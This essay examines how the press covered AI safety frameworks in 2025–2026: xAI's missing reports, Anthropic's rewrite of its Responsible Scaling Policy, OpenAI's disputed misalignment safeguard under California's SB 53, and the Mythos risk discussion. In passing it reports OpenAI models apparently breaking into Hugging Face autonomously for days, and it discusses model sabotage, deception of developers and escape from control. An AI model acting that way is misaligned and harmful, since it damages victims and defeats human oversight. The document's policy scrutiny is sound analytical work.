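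In July, Fortune and Futurism both reported that xAI had published nothing about Grok 4's safety. The later story was arguably more newsworthy, because xAI had set itself a very lenient limit and exceeded it within a week. But it was also harder to report, because the test, MASK, deliberately puts models under pressure to lie. "Grok lies 72% of the time" would have been a striking but inaccurate headline, and a careful reporter would have had to explain the test before getting to the news. The model was also a tool for programmers that most readers had never heard of.

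### What happens when the document arrives

A reporter can verify that a document is missing by looking at the company's website, and no one needs to understand virology or fine-tuning to follow the story. The company also can't say much in reply. Google disputed that it had reneged on a promise, but it never disputed that the report was missing. Such a story may also put pressure on the company, though that would be hard to prove here. Google's card came out a week after Fortune's article, but Google had already told Fortune that it was on the way.

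The disadvantage is that the company can end the story by publishing something, however weak. xAI went from having no safety report to having a model card and a framework. Anyone tracking which companies had these documents would have recorded an improvement, even though some of what xAI published was weaker than its own draft. A company that writes little also gives its critics less to quote, so it may draw less criticism than one that publishes a long policy and amends a footnote.

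Fortune returned to the story the day after Google published its model card. Bankston made that easier by posting a detailed criticism on X almost immediately, which a reporter on deadline could quote. Stein-Perlman's criticism of xAI came out two weeks after the framework, when the framework was no longer news.

SB 53 now requires large developers to have frameworks, so there should be fewer missing ones to report. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August text on 30 December, begins by stating that it complies with the law. xAI published another version in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute still gave the company a failing grade the following month, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

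## Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Discussion of the 2025 insider footnote had stayed among specialists, but the mainstream press covered this change within a day. Time reported it as an exclusive, and CNN, the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg, The Hill and Semafor followed. The headlines were right that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but the stories were less reliable about what exactly it had promised. The other things Anthropic removed that day are much easier to find in specialist writing.

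### What Anthropic changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite, and the company did little to help readers compare it with version 2.2. Its updates page links to marked-up copies of the versions just before and just after 3.0, but not of 3.0 itself. The changelog describes individual changes for the three previous revisions, but for 3.0 it has only the line "a comprehensive rewrite" and a link to the announcement, which omits most of the deletions.

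| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Interim measures, then withdrawal of the model; a pause in training if the Security Standard is not met | No general rule; Anthropic promises to delay in two situations |
| Careless competitors | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | The main reason for the policy's new structure |
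| Security against theft by states | Expected or required of Anthropic at the higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for doing an entry-level researcher's job | Only the higher threshold |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold, but a promise to test models and consult experts | Absent |
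| Sabotage by a model | Part of the written argument that the lower research threshold requires | A threshold of its own |
| When Anthropic reassesses risk | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | Every three to six months, with extra discussion of significantly more capable models |
| Emergencies | Procedures and exercises, including for pausing training | Absent |
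| Notice to the US government | Required if a model needs more than ASL-2 | Absent |

In version 2.2, Anthropic's detailed rule for pausing covered only ASL-3. Because ASL-3 safeguards had been in place since May 2025, the rule had little practical effect by 2026. The promise to pause still mattered for the next level up. Anthropic had said on the first page that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, and had committed to working out the safeguards for each higher threshold before training a model that reached it. Version 3.0 contains neither commitment.

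An appendix describes the two situations in which Anthropic would still delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones at the old AI R&D-5 level, which can fit two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. Under a third clause, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

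None of this applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. It also doesn't apply to a model that could help a team of experts create a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19 but isn't "highly capable" at research. For that model, Anthropic promises to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, identify the most worrying ways an attack could happen, and share recommendations with policymakers.

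Version 3.0 also introduced the separate columns for Anthropic's own plans and for the whole industry. The industry column is stricter. At the two highest thresholds, it calls for security roughly at "SL4", a level defined by the think tank RAND and meant to stop most state-backed theft of model weights. In its own column for automated research, Anthropic instead promises ambitious security research projects and a system for logging and checking all important internal AI development.

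The new policy adds two kinds of document, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports are due every three to six months and must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the danger, and admit when a model is risky in absolute terms even if rivals' models are just as risky. If that comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, whereas under version 2.2 Anthropic only had to inform them. The Roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade itself on them.

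Version 3.0 also drops the most demanding part of the old policy, the rule that Anthropic must treat a doubtful case as a crossed threshold. The threshold for automated research now applies once "we determine" that a model has the ability, and the lower research threshold is gone. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Although a new sabotage threshold covers some of the same danger and applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible, Anthropic dropped the rule on doubtful cases just as it was about to face one.

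### The first stories

Perrigo, who had covered Claude Opus 4 for Time, wrote the exclusive. He again interviewed Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and so had a formal role in proposing the change. Kaplan told him that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Mowshowitz quotes much of Perrigo's story in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*.

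Perrigo also quoted an outside expert, Chris Painter, METR's director of policy. Painter thought Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because ways of measuring and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and never sets off an alarm because no fixed threshold forces the company to stop and decide at a particular moment. This may be the best short explanation in the general coverage of why thresholds matter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* repeated Painter's remark about triage.

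Perrigo overstated the old policy. He wrote that in 2023 Anthropic "committed to never train an AI system" unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The 2023 text did commit Anthropic to pause, but mainly if it lacked measures to protect the model weights, and it contained no guarantee. He also wrote that earlier policies had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safeguards. In version 2.2, the footnote about careless competitors meant the bar was not categorical.

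CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), by Clare Duffy and Lisa Eadicicco, came out the next day. It opened by contrasting "self-imposed guardrails" with a new "nonbinding safety framework that it says can and will change". The contrast over change is weak, because Anthropic had reserved the right to change every version of the framework. Anthropic does call the goals in the Roadmap nonbinding, but it presents the Risk Reports and the ASL-3 protections as measures it will carry out regardless of what its rivals do.

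CNN also reported that, according to Anthropic's blog post, shortcomings in the old policy "could hinder its ability to compete in a rapidly growing AI market". The post doesn't contain that argument. In it, Anthropic blames unclear evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic does worry about falling behind, but because it would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A sceptic may well think money was the real reason, but CNN presented it as Anthropic's own explanation.

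*Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, dated the announcement 25 February, a day late, perhaps because of the time difference. Surprisingly, its summary box included Anthropic's plans to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps and regular Risk Reports. According to the label on the box, an AI system wrote the summary and the newsroom reviewed it.

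Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, published at the end of that week, mentions neither document. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, had interviewed Kaplan himself and spent most of the short piece on the principle Anthropic was abandoning. He also wrote that if Anthropic had a substantial lead it would "hold itself to its original commitments". The commitment in the appendix is weaker. It covers only highly capable models, and it calls for a strong argument along the lines of the new recommendations, not for the old safeguards.

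### Anthropic's reasons

Kaplan told Transformer that Anthropic had hoped its commitments would lead to legislation or a treaty, but that this hadn't happened. He said that if the company stopped training leading models while others carried on, it would lose its credibility to talk about the risks.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published on the day of the release, is a much longer defence. Its most interesting parts describe the old policy's effects inside Anthropic. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity.

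He had expected tests to show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Instead, Anthropic was in what he calls a "grey zone". Nine months after applying ASL-3, it still could not show that the risk was low, and even a well-resourced randomised trial had not shown that it was high. He thought most people would see a pause in the grey zone as crying wolf.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years, so anyone who declared that a model had crossed a threshold would greatly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

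Last, he argued that a promise motivates people only if they can keep it. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks improved, he wrote, because the policy made them a shared goal for teams that had other priorities. The distant requirements of ASL-4 didn't have that effect, he said, and staff either considered long shots or made small improvements and hoped they had time. He compared this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for the world record.

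Karnofsky disclosed that some people had believed ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had assumed a less demanding standard. Greenblatt and Habryka had been arguing about this question from outside Anthropic in 2025.

The argument about pressure is the most persuasive, since it comes from someone who felt it, but it also counts against Anthropic. Mowshowitz, crediting another critic, argued that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure its models accurately when the results have serious consequences for it, its experiment in governing itself has failed. One remedy is to remove those consequences. Another is to have someone else do the measuring, but version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and also leaves out important information. Anthropic says that no well-established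 organisations do this kind of work yet.

As evidence that stronger security is out of reach, both the announcement and Karnofsky's post cite RAND's judgement that its top level, SL5, is "currently not possible". That doesn't show that SL4 was impossible, and version 3.0 asks the industry for something roughly like SL4. SL5 still has some relevance, because version 2.2 had left open whether the research threshold would need more than ASL-4 security. Karnofsky's own view that Anthropic could not reach SL4 in time is better evidence, but it is one insider's estimate.

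### "Cannot" and "will not"

Hashim's sharpest objection in Transformer was to Anthropic's repeated statement that it "cannot" commit to certain practices unilaterally. He called this "playing word games" and thought "will not" would be more accurate.

He is right about the sentences he had in mind. Anthropic writes of its recommendations to the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But a company can always meet a safety standard by not building the model, and Anthropic had a policy committing it to something like that until the day before. Its staff gave reasons for choosing not to pause and didn't argue that pausing was impossible. Kaplan said it wouldn't help anyone, and Karnofsky wrote that slowing down wouldn't be "a good idea for Anthropic on the merits".

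Elsewhere in the policy, "cannot" is more accurate than "will not". For example, Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" that its defences will hold against attackers who keep adapting, and no developer could. The objection is still one of the best close readings from the first week, because the choice of verb determines whether readers see the change as a decision or as something that happened to the company.

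### Whether the headline was fair

Time reported in its headline that Anthropic "drops flagship safety pledge". Perrigo was slightly more exact in his first sentence, where he called it the "central pledge" of a flagship policy. Two serious objections to the headline are that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that the pledge had never been unconditional.

The conditions had loosened well before 2026. Williams and Freund traced the exception for competitors through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy had a narrow emergency clause. The second version, in October 2024, replaced it with a broader exception, which version 2.2 kept in a footnote. Karnofsky was therefore correct when he said that the policy already allowed for a situation in which others weren't holding back.

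In version 3.0, Anthropic goes further than admitting this. Under the old footnote, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival behaved badly. Now, according to Williams and Freund, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic could be the first company to cross a threshold and still go ahead.

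The freedom to revise the policy is a weak defense, because a company that deletes a promise by following its own amendment procedure has still dropped it. Anthropic had advertised the 2023 commitment to the British government, and its employees had defended it. Mowshowitz reproduces comments in which Hubinger scolded a critic for missing how clear the conditions for a pause were. He also quotes Habryka's recollection that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replied that he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

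Anthropic's defenders concede much of the criticism of how the company presented its earlier commitments. Karnofsky wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He also called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thought version 3.0 was an improvement, told critics that the company and many of its staff had presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and counted himself among those who had acted poorly.

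So the headline was fair. "Breaks" would have been harder to defend, because no public evidence shows that Anthropic had trained a model past a point where the old policy required it to stop. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did break promises, in the sense that people relied on what it told them when choosing where to work and whom to support. Habryka's position is perhaps the most reasonable. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promises.

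### What the slower readers found

Williams and Freund published their analysis within about three weeks and updated it on 17 March. Mowshowitz published his first post, about trust, on 1 April and his second, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, on 3 April. Only the articles by Transformer, Williams and Freund, and Mowshowitz are available in full, so if any other name is missing from a row below, that doesn't necessarily mean the source left the point out.

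| Change in version 3.0 | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| Pause commitment dropped | Time, Transformer, Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz; CNN and NDTV in general terms |
| When Anthropic would still delay | Mowshowitz; Transformer, and Williams and Freund in part |
| Company plans separate from industry recommendations | Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz |
| Risk Reports and the Roadmap | NDTV, Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz |
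| Security against states becomes a recommendation | Williams and Freund; Mowshowitz in part |
| Lower research threshold dropped | Williams and Freund |
| Sabotage threshold added | Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz |
| Cyber operations removed | Williams and Freund, Mowshowitz |
| Effective-compute checkpoints removed | Mowshowitz |
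| Emergency procedures and notice to the US government removed | Mowshowitz |
| Doubtful cases no longer count as crossing a threshold | None of them |

Mowshowitz agreed with Time's headline and then listed removals it didn't mention. Most of the list is correct. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds without explaining why. A fourfold rise in effective compute no longer triggers anything. Anthropic instead follows a calendar and its own judgement of when a new model is "significantly more capable". It also dropped its promises to prepare for emergencies and to rehearse them. Mowshowitz worried that a company that never practises for a pause may be unable to carry one out. The notice to the US government is gone and nothing in the policy replaces it, though Anthropic says it deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

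Mowshowitz was right that cyber operations were "fully gone", but version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to little on them. It set no cyber threshold and required no particular safeguards. Anthropic had promised only to test for hacking ability, consult experts and write up important results. Williams and Freund made this clear in a footnote, although they misquoted the policy's "ongoing assessment" as "active assessment". The deletion looked odder that April, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of how well it could hack.

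He also wrote that Anthropic no longer checks for autonomy because it assumes its models have it. The old checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, is indeed missing. METR roughly estimated that February that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours half the time, so the checkpoint had probably stopped being useful. But the new sabotage threshold partly depends on how well a model can pursue goals by itself.

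It is unclear whether any general outlet reported these deletions. Anthropic didn't mention them in its announcement, so a reporter would have had to read version 2.2 as well to find them. By the time Mowshowitz published his list, the change was more than five weeks old.

The slower readers made mistakes as well. Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic tried hard to match competitors' strong safety measures and failed, it wouldn't delay a model. He had conflated two clauses of the appendix. Anthropic does promise to delay if all its competitors can make strong arguments for safety, and it keeps the freedom not to delay only where a single rival has a better safeguard. He also wrote that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders, but strict protection of that kind is Anthropic's recommendation for the industry. In his first post he put quotation marks around a paraphrase of the old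 footnote about competitors, though the paraphrase was accurate in substance.

Williams and Freund say in their summary that Anthropic commits to matching competitors' better safeguards at similar cost. The policy promises only to try, as they correctly explain further down. They added information about this commitment in their March update.

They also changed their minds, which is unusual in this coverage. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mostly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but they became more positive after working through the details. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, they valued the reporting on internal models, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise and later used its exception, it would have had a reason to play down the risk its own models added,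 and they thought it was better to be honest about the constraints. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and they pointed out that Anthropic's own reasoning implied it should be pushing harder for regulation.

Mowshowitz read the same documents and became more worried. He mainly objected that the new policy repeatedly calls for "a strong argument" and lets Anthropic decide whether its own argument is strong. He tested this on the 104-page first Risk Report. On sabotage, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous long-term goals, that tests had found no sign of any, and that the model wasn't capable enough to hide or act on them. Mowshowitz accepted the conclusion but thought only the points about capability gave it much support, and those will weaken as models improve. He doubted that Anthropic would stop finding its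 arguments strong when he did. He suggested that future reports include a section on risks not considered, so that Anthropic would have to explain omissions such as cyberattacks.

On 2 April, between Mowshowitz's two posts, Anthropic issued version 3.1, saying that readers had noticed two places where the wording could be clearer. One change specified that the research threshold refers to doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. The other stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. No one had doubted that freedom, and it falls well short of a commitment to pause. At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work, although the company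 did not say that critics had prompted the change.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic published the rewrite during its worst week yet with the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until five o'clock on Friday 27 February to comply.

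Hashim thought the dispute had "buried" the policy change, and that was true of his own newsletter's week, which he said headlines about the Pentagon had dominated. But the dispute seems to have given general outlets a second reason to cover the change. CNN's full headline placed the dropped promise "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon", and NDTV and Enterprise AI World also joined the two stories in their headlines. A revised safety framework is much harder to sell to a general editor than a story about a safety company abandoning a safety promise while defying the Pentagon over safety. Nobody has counted the stories, so this judgement is based on a handful of headlines.

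Pairing the policy change with the Pentagon dispute probably misled some readers. The phrase "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense" in Enterprise AI World's headline suggests that the government forced the change, but the evidence points the other way. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. Thomas said that discussions of something like version 3.0 were open to staff as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated widely for at least three months. The Pentagon's demands also concerned how customers may use Claude, which Anthropic governs through its contracts and usage rules. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, so changing it would not have met those demands.

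SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* summarises a CNN interview clip in which Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said the shift reflected Anthropic's confidence in its product and not military pressure. He was right to separate the shift from military pressure, though neither Kaplan nor Karnofsky gave confidence in the product as a reason. Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved the changes only "very recently", so the Pentagon dispute might have affected the timing, but no one has produced evidence that it did.

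The connection also kept the story in the news for longer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, written for readers without a technical background, covered the dropped commitment after 5 March, in an issue that led with the Pentagon declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. The deletions that Mowshowitz listed in April were not connected to a comparable news event.

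## Checking new models against the published text, 2026

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little except embarrassment. When xAI exceeded its limit on dishonest answers within a week of setting it, searches found only one newsroom that reported it. From January 2026, California's SB 53 increased the risk for the largest developers. In the first half of the year, critics used the companies' own publications to criticize three new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though the law was central to only one of the disputes.

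### What the law made enforceable

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which a model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

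Under California's law, a company writes the safety framework it has to follow. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of these. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California had to make in implementing the law.

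A company may also weaken its framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can change a promise weeks before telling the public. Anthropic's version 2.2 was stricter because it required the company to publish amendments before they took effect.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each. Lawmakers had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A company is liable if it fails to comply with its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about complying. The law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but the exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misread its framework might therefore escape a penalty for saying it had complied and still owe one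 for not complying.

The law also requires a large developer, before or when it releases a new model, to summarise its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework. The developer may do this in the system card, so a sentence there about what the framework requires can matter in court.

### The safeguard OpenAI said it did not need

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, and Altman announced that it was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says more cautiously that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the warning levels on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one, which simulated attacks on a computer network, the model succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

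Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability. The disputed requirement, in the framework's table of thresholds, is for safeguards of a High standard "against misalignment" (harmful aims of the model's own) "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by OpenAI's own staff.

OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not met this standard. It had monitored its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, so it could not prevent harm. The company wrote that the monitoring fell short of what "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". The argument was therefore mostly about whether OpenAI needed the safeguards at all.

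OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

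The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risks. The first risk is that attackers could automate and multiply their attacks. The second, whose description begins with the phrase about long-range autonomy, is that a model could get past OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI reads the safeguard against misalignment as addressing the second risk, and so as unnecessary when that risk is absent. The heading of the safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", gives this reading some support.

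The critics read the table from left to right: once a model reaches High, everything in the last column applies. That reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI attached one condition to this safeguard, that the internal use be "large-scale", and could have attached another. A second table, on abilities that have no thresholds, lists a misalignment report as a potential response if a model is High "in any of the Tracked Categories". This doesn't settle the matter, because the report is only a potential response and appears in the row for long-range autonomy.

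Some critics denied that the text was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Mowshowitz agreed with him in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. However, AI Lab Watch had pointed out the ambiguity in a footnote on the day version 2 came out. That supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear, and also shows that the company had ten months to fix it before the disputed release.

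Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed good grounds to think that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for such autonomy and was relying on proxies. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security lab Irregular gave it.

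Mowshowitz argued that if OpenAI couldn't rule out the ability, it had to assume the model had it. OpenAI followed that principle for hacking, applying the High safeguards because it couldn't rule High out. But for autonomy, it took a lack of evidence as a reason to go without the safeguards. Version 2 doesn't clearly forbid this. Mowshowitz wrote of "High capability in autonomy", but the framework has no High level for long-range autonomy, and so no rule about doubtful cases there.

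### The allegation in Fortune

Fortune (2026) reported the High rating on launch day and correctly explained that OpenAI would not release a High model without first putting safeguards in place. Its story on version 2 the year before had got that rule wrong. Five days later, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul commitments, was accusing OpenAI of breaking that law.

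Nolan explained that SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and described what the missing safeguards were for. She quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nolan added that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

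The article never mentions that the clause covers internal use. Nolan wrote that OpenAI didn't appear to have the safeguards in place "before deployment", and the headline connects the alleged violation to the "latest model release". But the framework allowed OpenAI to release the model to customers without this safeguard. If OpenAI broke the rule, it did so by letting its own staff use the model widely, perhaps before anyone outside the company knew about it. The article also quotes OpenAI's "in conjunction with" but not the clause itself, so readers could not compare the two.

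Nolan introduced Calvin as one of "some safety researchers" who disputed OpenAI's interpretation. She gave his job title, which makes clear that he is a lawyer, but didn't mention that his organisation was one of three sponsors of SB 53, as the California Assembly's analysis records. Readers might have wanted to know this, though it doesn't make him wrong about the clause.

The article said that fines could run into the millions, depending on the severity and duration of the violation. The law does not mention duration, and it caps the fine for each violation, so OpenAI would owe millions only if a court found several. Mowshowitz repeated the figure and thought it too small to matter. If a fine were the only concern, he wrote, he wouldn't have delayed the release by even a day to avoid it.

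Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story. An accusation of breaking the law needs more care than Adler's complaint about fine-tuning in 2025, which was about a weakened promise, and the company's answer deserves more prominence.

A representative of the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It is unclear whether the office opened one.

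Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. He had a point, since OpenAI could have added the condition about autonomy to its table on the morning of the release, then published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Instead it put a note in the system card and promised to clarify the meaning in a future version. On 1 September it was still linking to the April 2025 text. If the note changed the framework's meaning, the deadline for publishing the change passed in March, but if it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing to publish.

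Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI appeared to have broken the law, but pointed out that California would be punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A rival with vaguer promises would have been much harder to catch.

### The clause returns after the Hugging Face breach

The February defence looked harder to reuse in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, reportedly working by themselves for days. In a second Fortune story, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI promised a technical report but did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached Critical.

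This was a closer reading of the framework than Fortune or Axios gave in August. Nolan described both ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity and quoted the instruction to "halt further development". She now correctly said that the misalignment safeguards were for large-scale internal use. She also reported a doubt of Johnston's that weakened his own case. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and he wasn't sure that the ones in the breach qualified. Her report appeared two weeks before OpenAI restated the threshold in its post about Astra, so she and her sources must have worked from the framework.

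But Nolan also wrote that the framework was "a voluntary commitment by OpenAI, rather than a legal requirement", although she had reported in February that California law made such commitments binding. The July story mentions the European Union's AI Act but not SB 53, so its readers would not have learned that a US official could take OpenAI to court over the clause.

Other outlets wrote about SB 53 that summer, mainly about what it lacked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had opposed. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that stricter rules would also help OpenAI by holding back competitors. In September the San Francisco site Mission Local published Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

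That headline is fair about incident reporting. Under SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and that doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. But California law separately required OpenAI to follow its own framework, which required the company to halt development if one of the models was already Critical.

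### When Anthropic had to discuss Mythos

The second dispute was about a deadline. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted because of the model's hacking ability, and published a document discussing the risk that the model might act on harmful aims of its own. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that the document was probably published too late under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

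Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to discuss how a new model changes its latest Risk Report when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those in the report. Anthropic must also do this within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model is in scope. A model is in scope if it could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is automatically in scope.

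| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos |
| Several weeks before 7 April | Some outside partners get access |
| 25 March | Earliest possible end of the 30 days, by the post's count |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, has extended access to more than 40 further organisations, and publishes the discussion |

The post describes the case about public deployment as the stronger one. Anthropic had not put Mythos on general sale, but in the system card it cited the rule on public deployment to explain why it was publishing a discussion. Anthropic therefore seemed to regard access for selected organisations as public deployment. Partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were also selected organisations, and Anthropic wrote that many of its partners had been using the model for weeks. The post reports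 finding no principled reason to count the later group but not the earlier one.

Anthropic described the early access as a "limited research access program", and could answer that a trial became a public deployment only when the company announced it. It could also argue that it never publicly deployed Mythos Preview and published the discussion voluntarily, though that would fit poorly with the system card. The post's preferred rule, that any use outside Anthropic is public, stretches the ordinary meaning of "public". The policy covers public and internal deployment, but giving a model to a few chosen outsiders is not obviously either. The post may overstate the case that Anthropic broke the rule, but Anthropic left "public" undefined.

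On the 30-day rule, Anthropic has more ways to have complied:

- Mythos may never have been in scope. Anthropic called the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models", which might not be a significant increase.
- Anthropic may have reached its decision late. The 30 days start when the company determines that a model is in scope, and nothing in the policy says when it must do so. If it decided after 8 March, it met the deadline.
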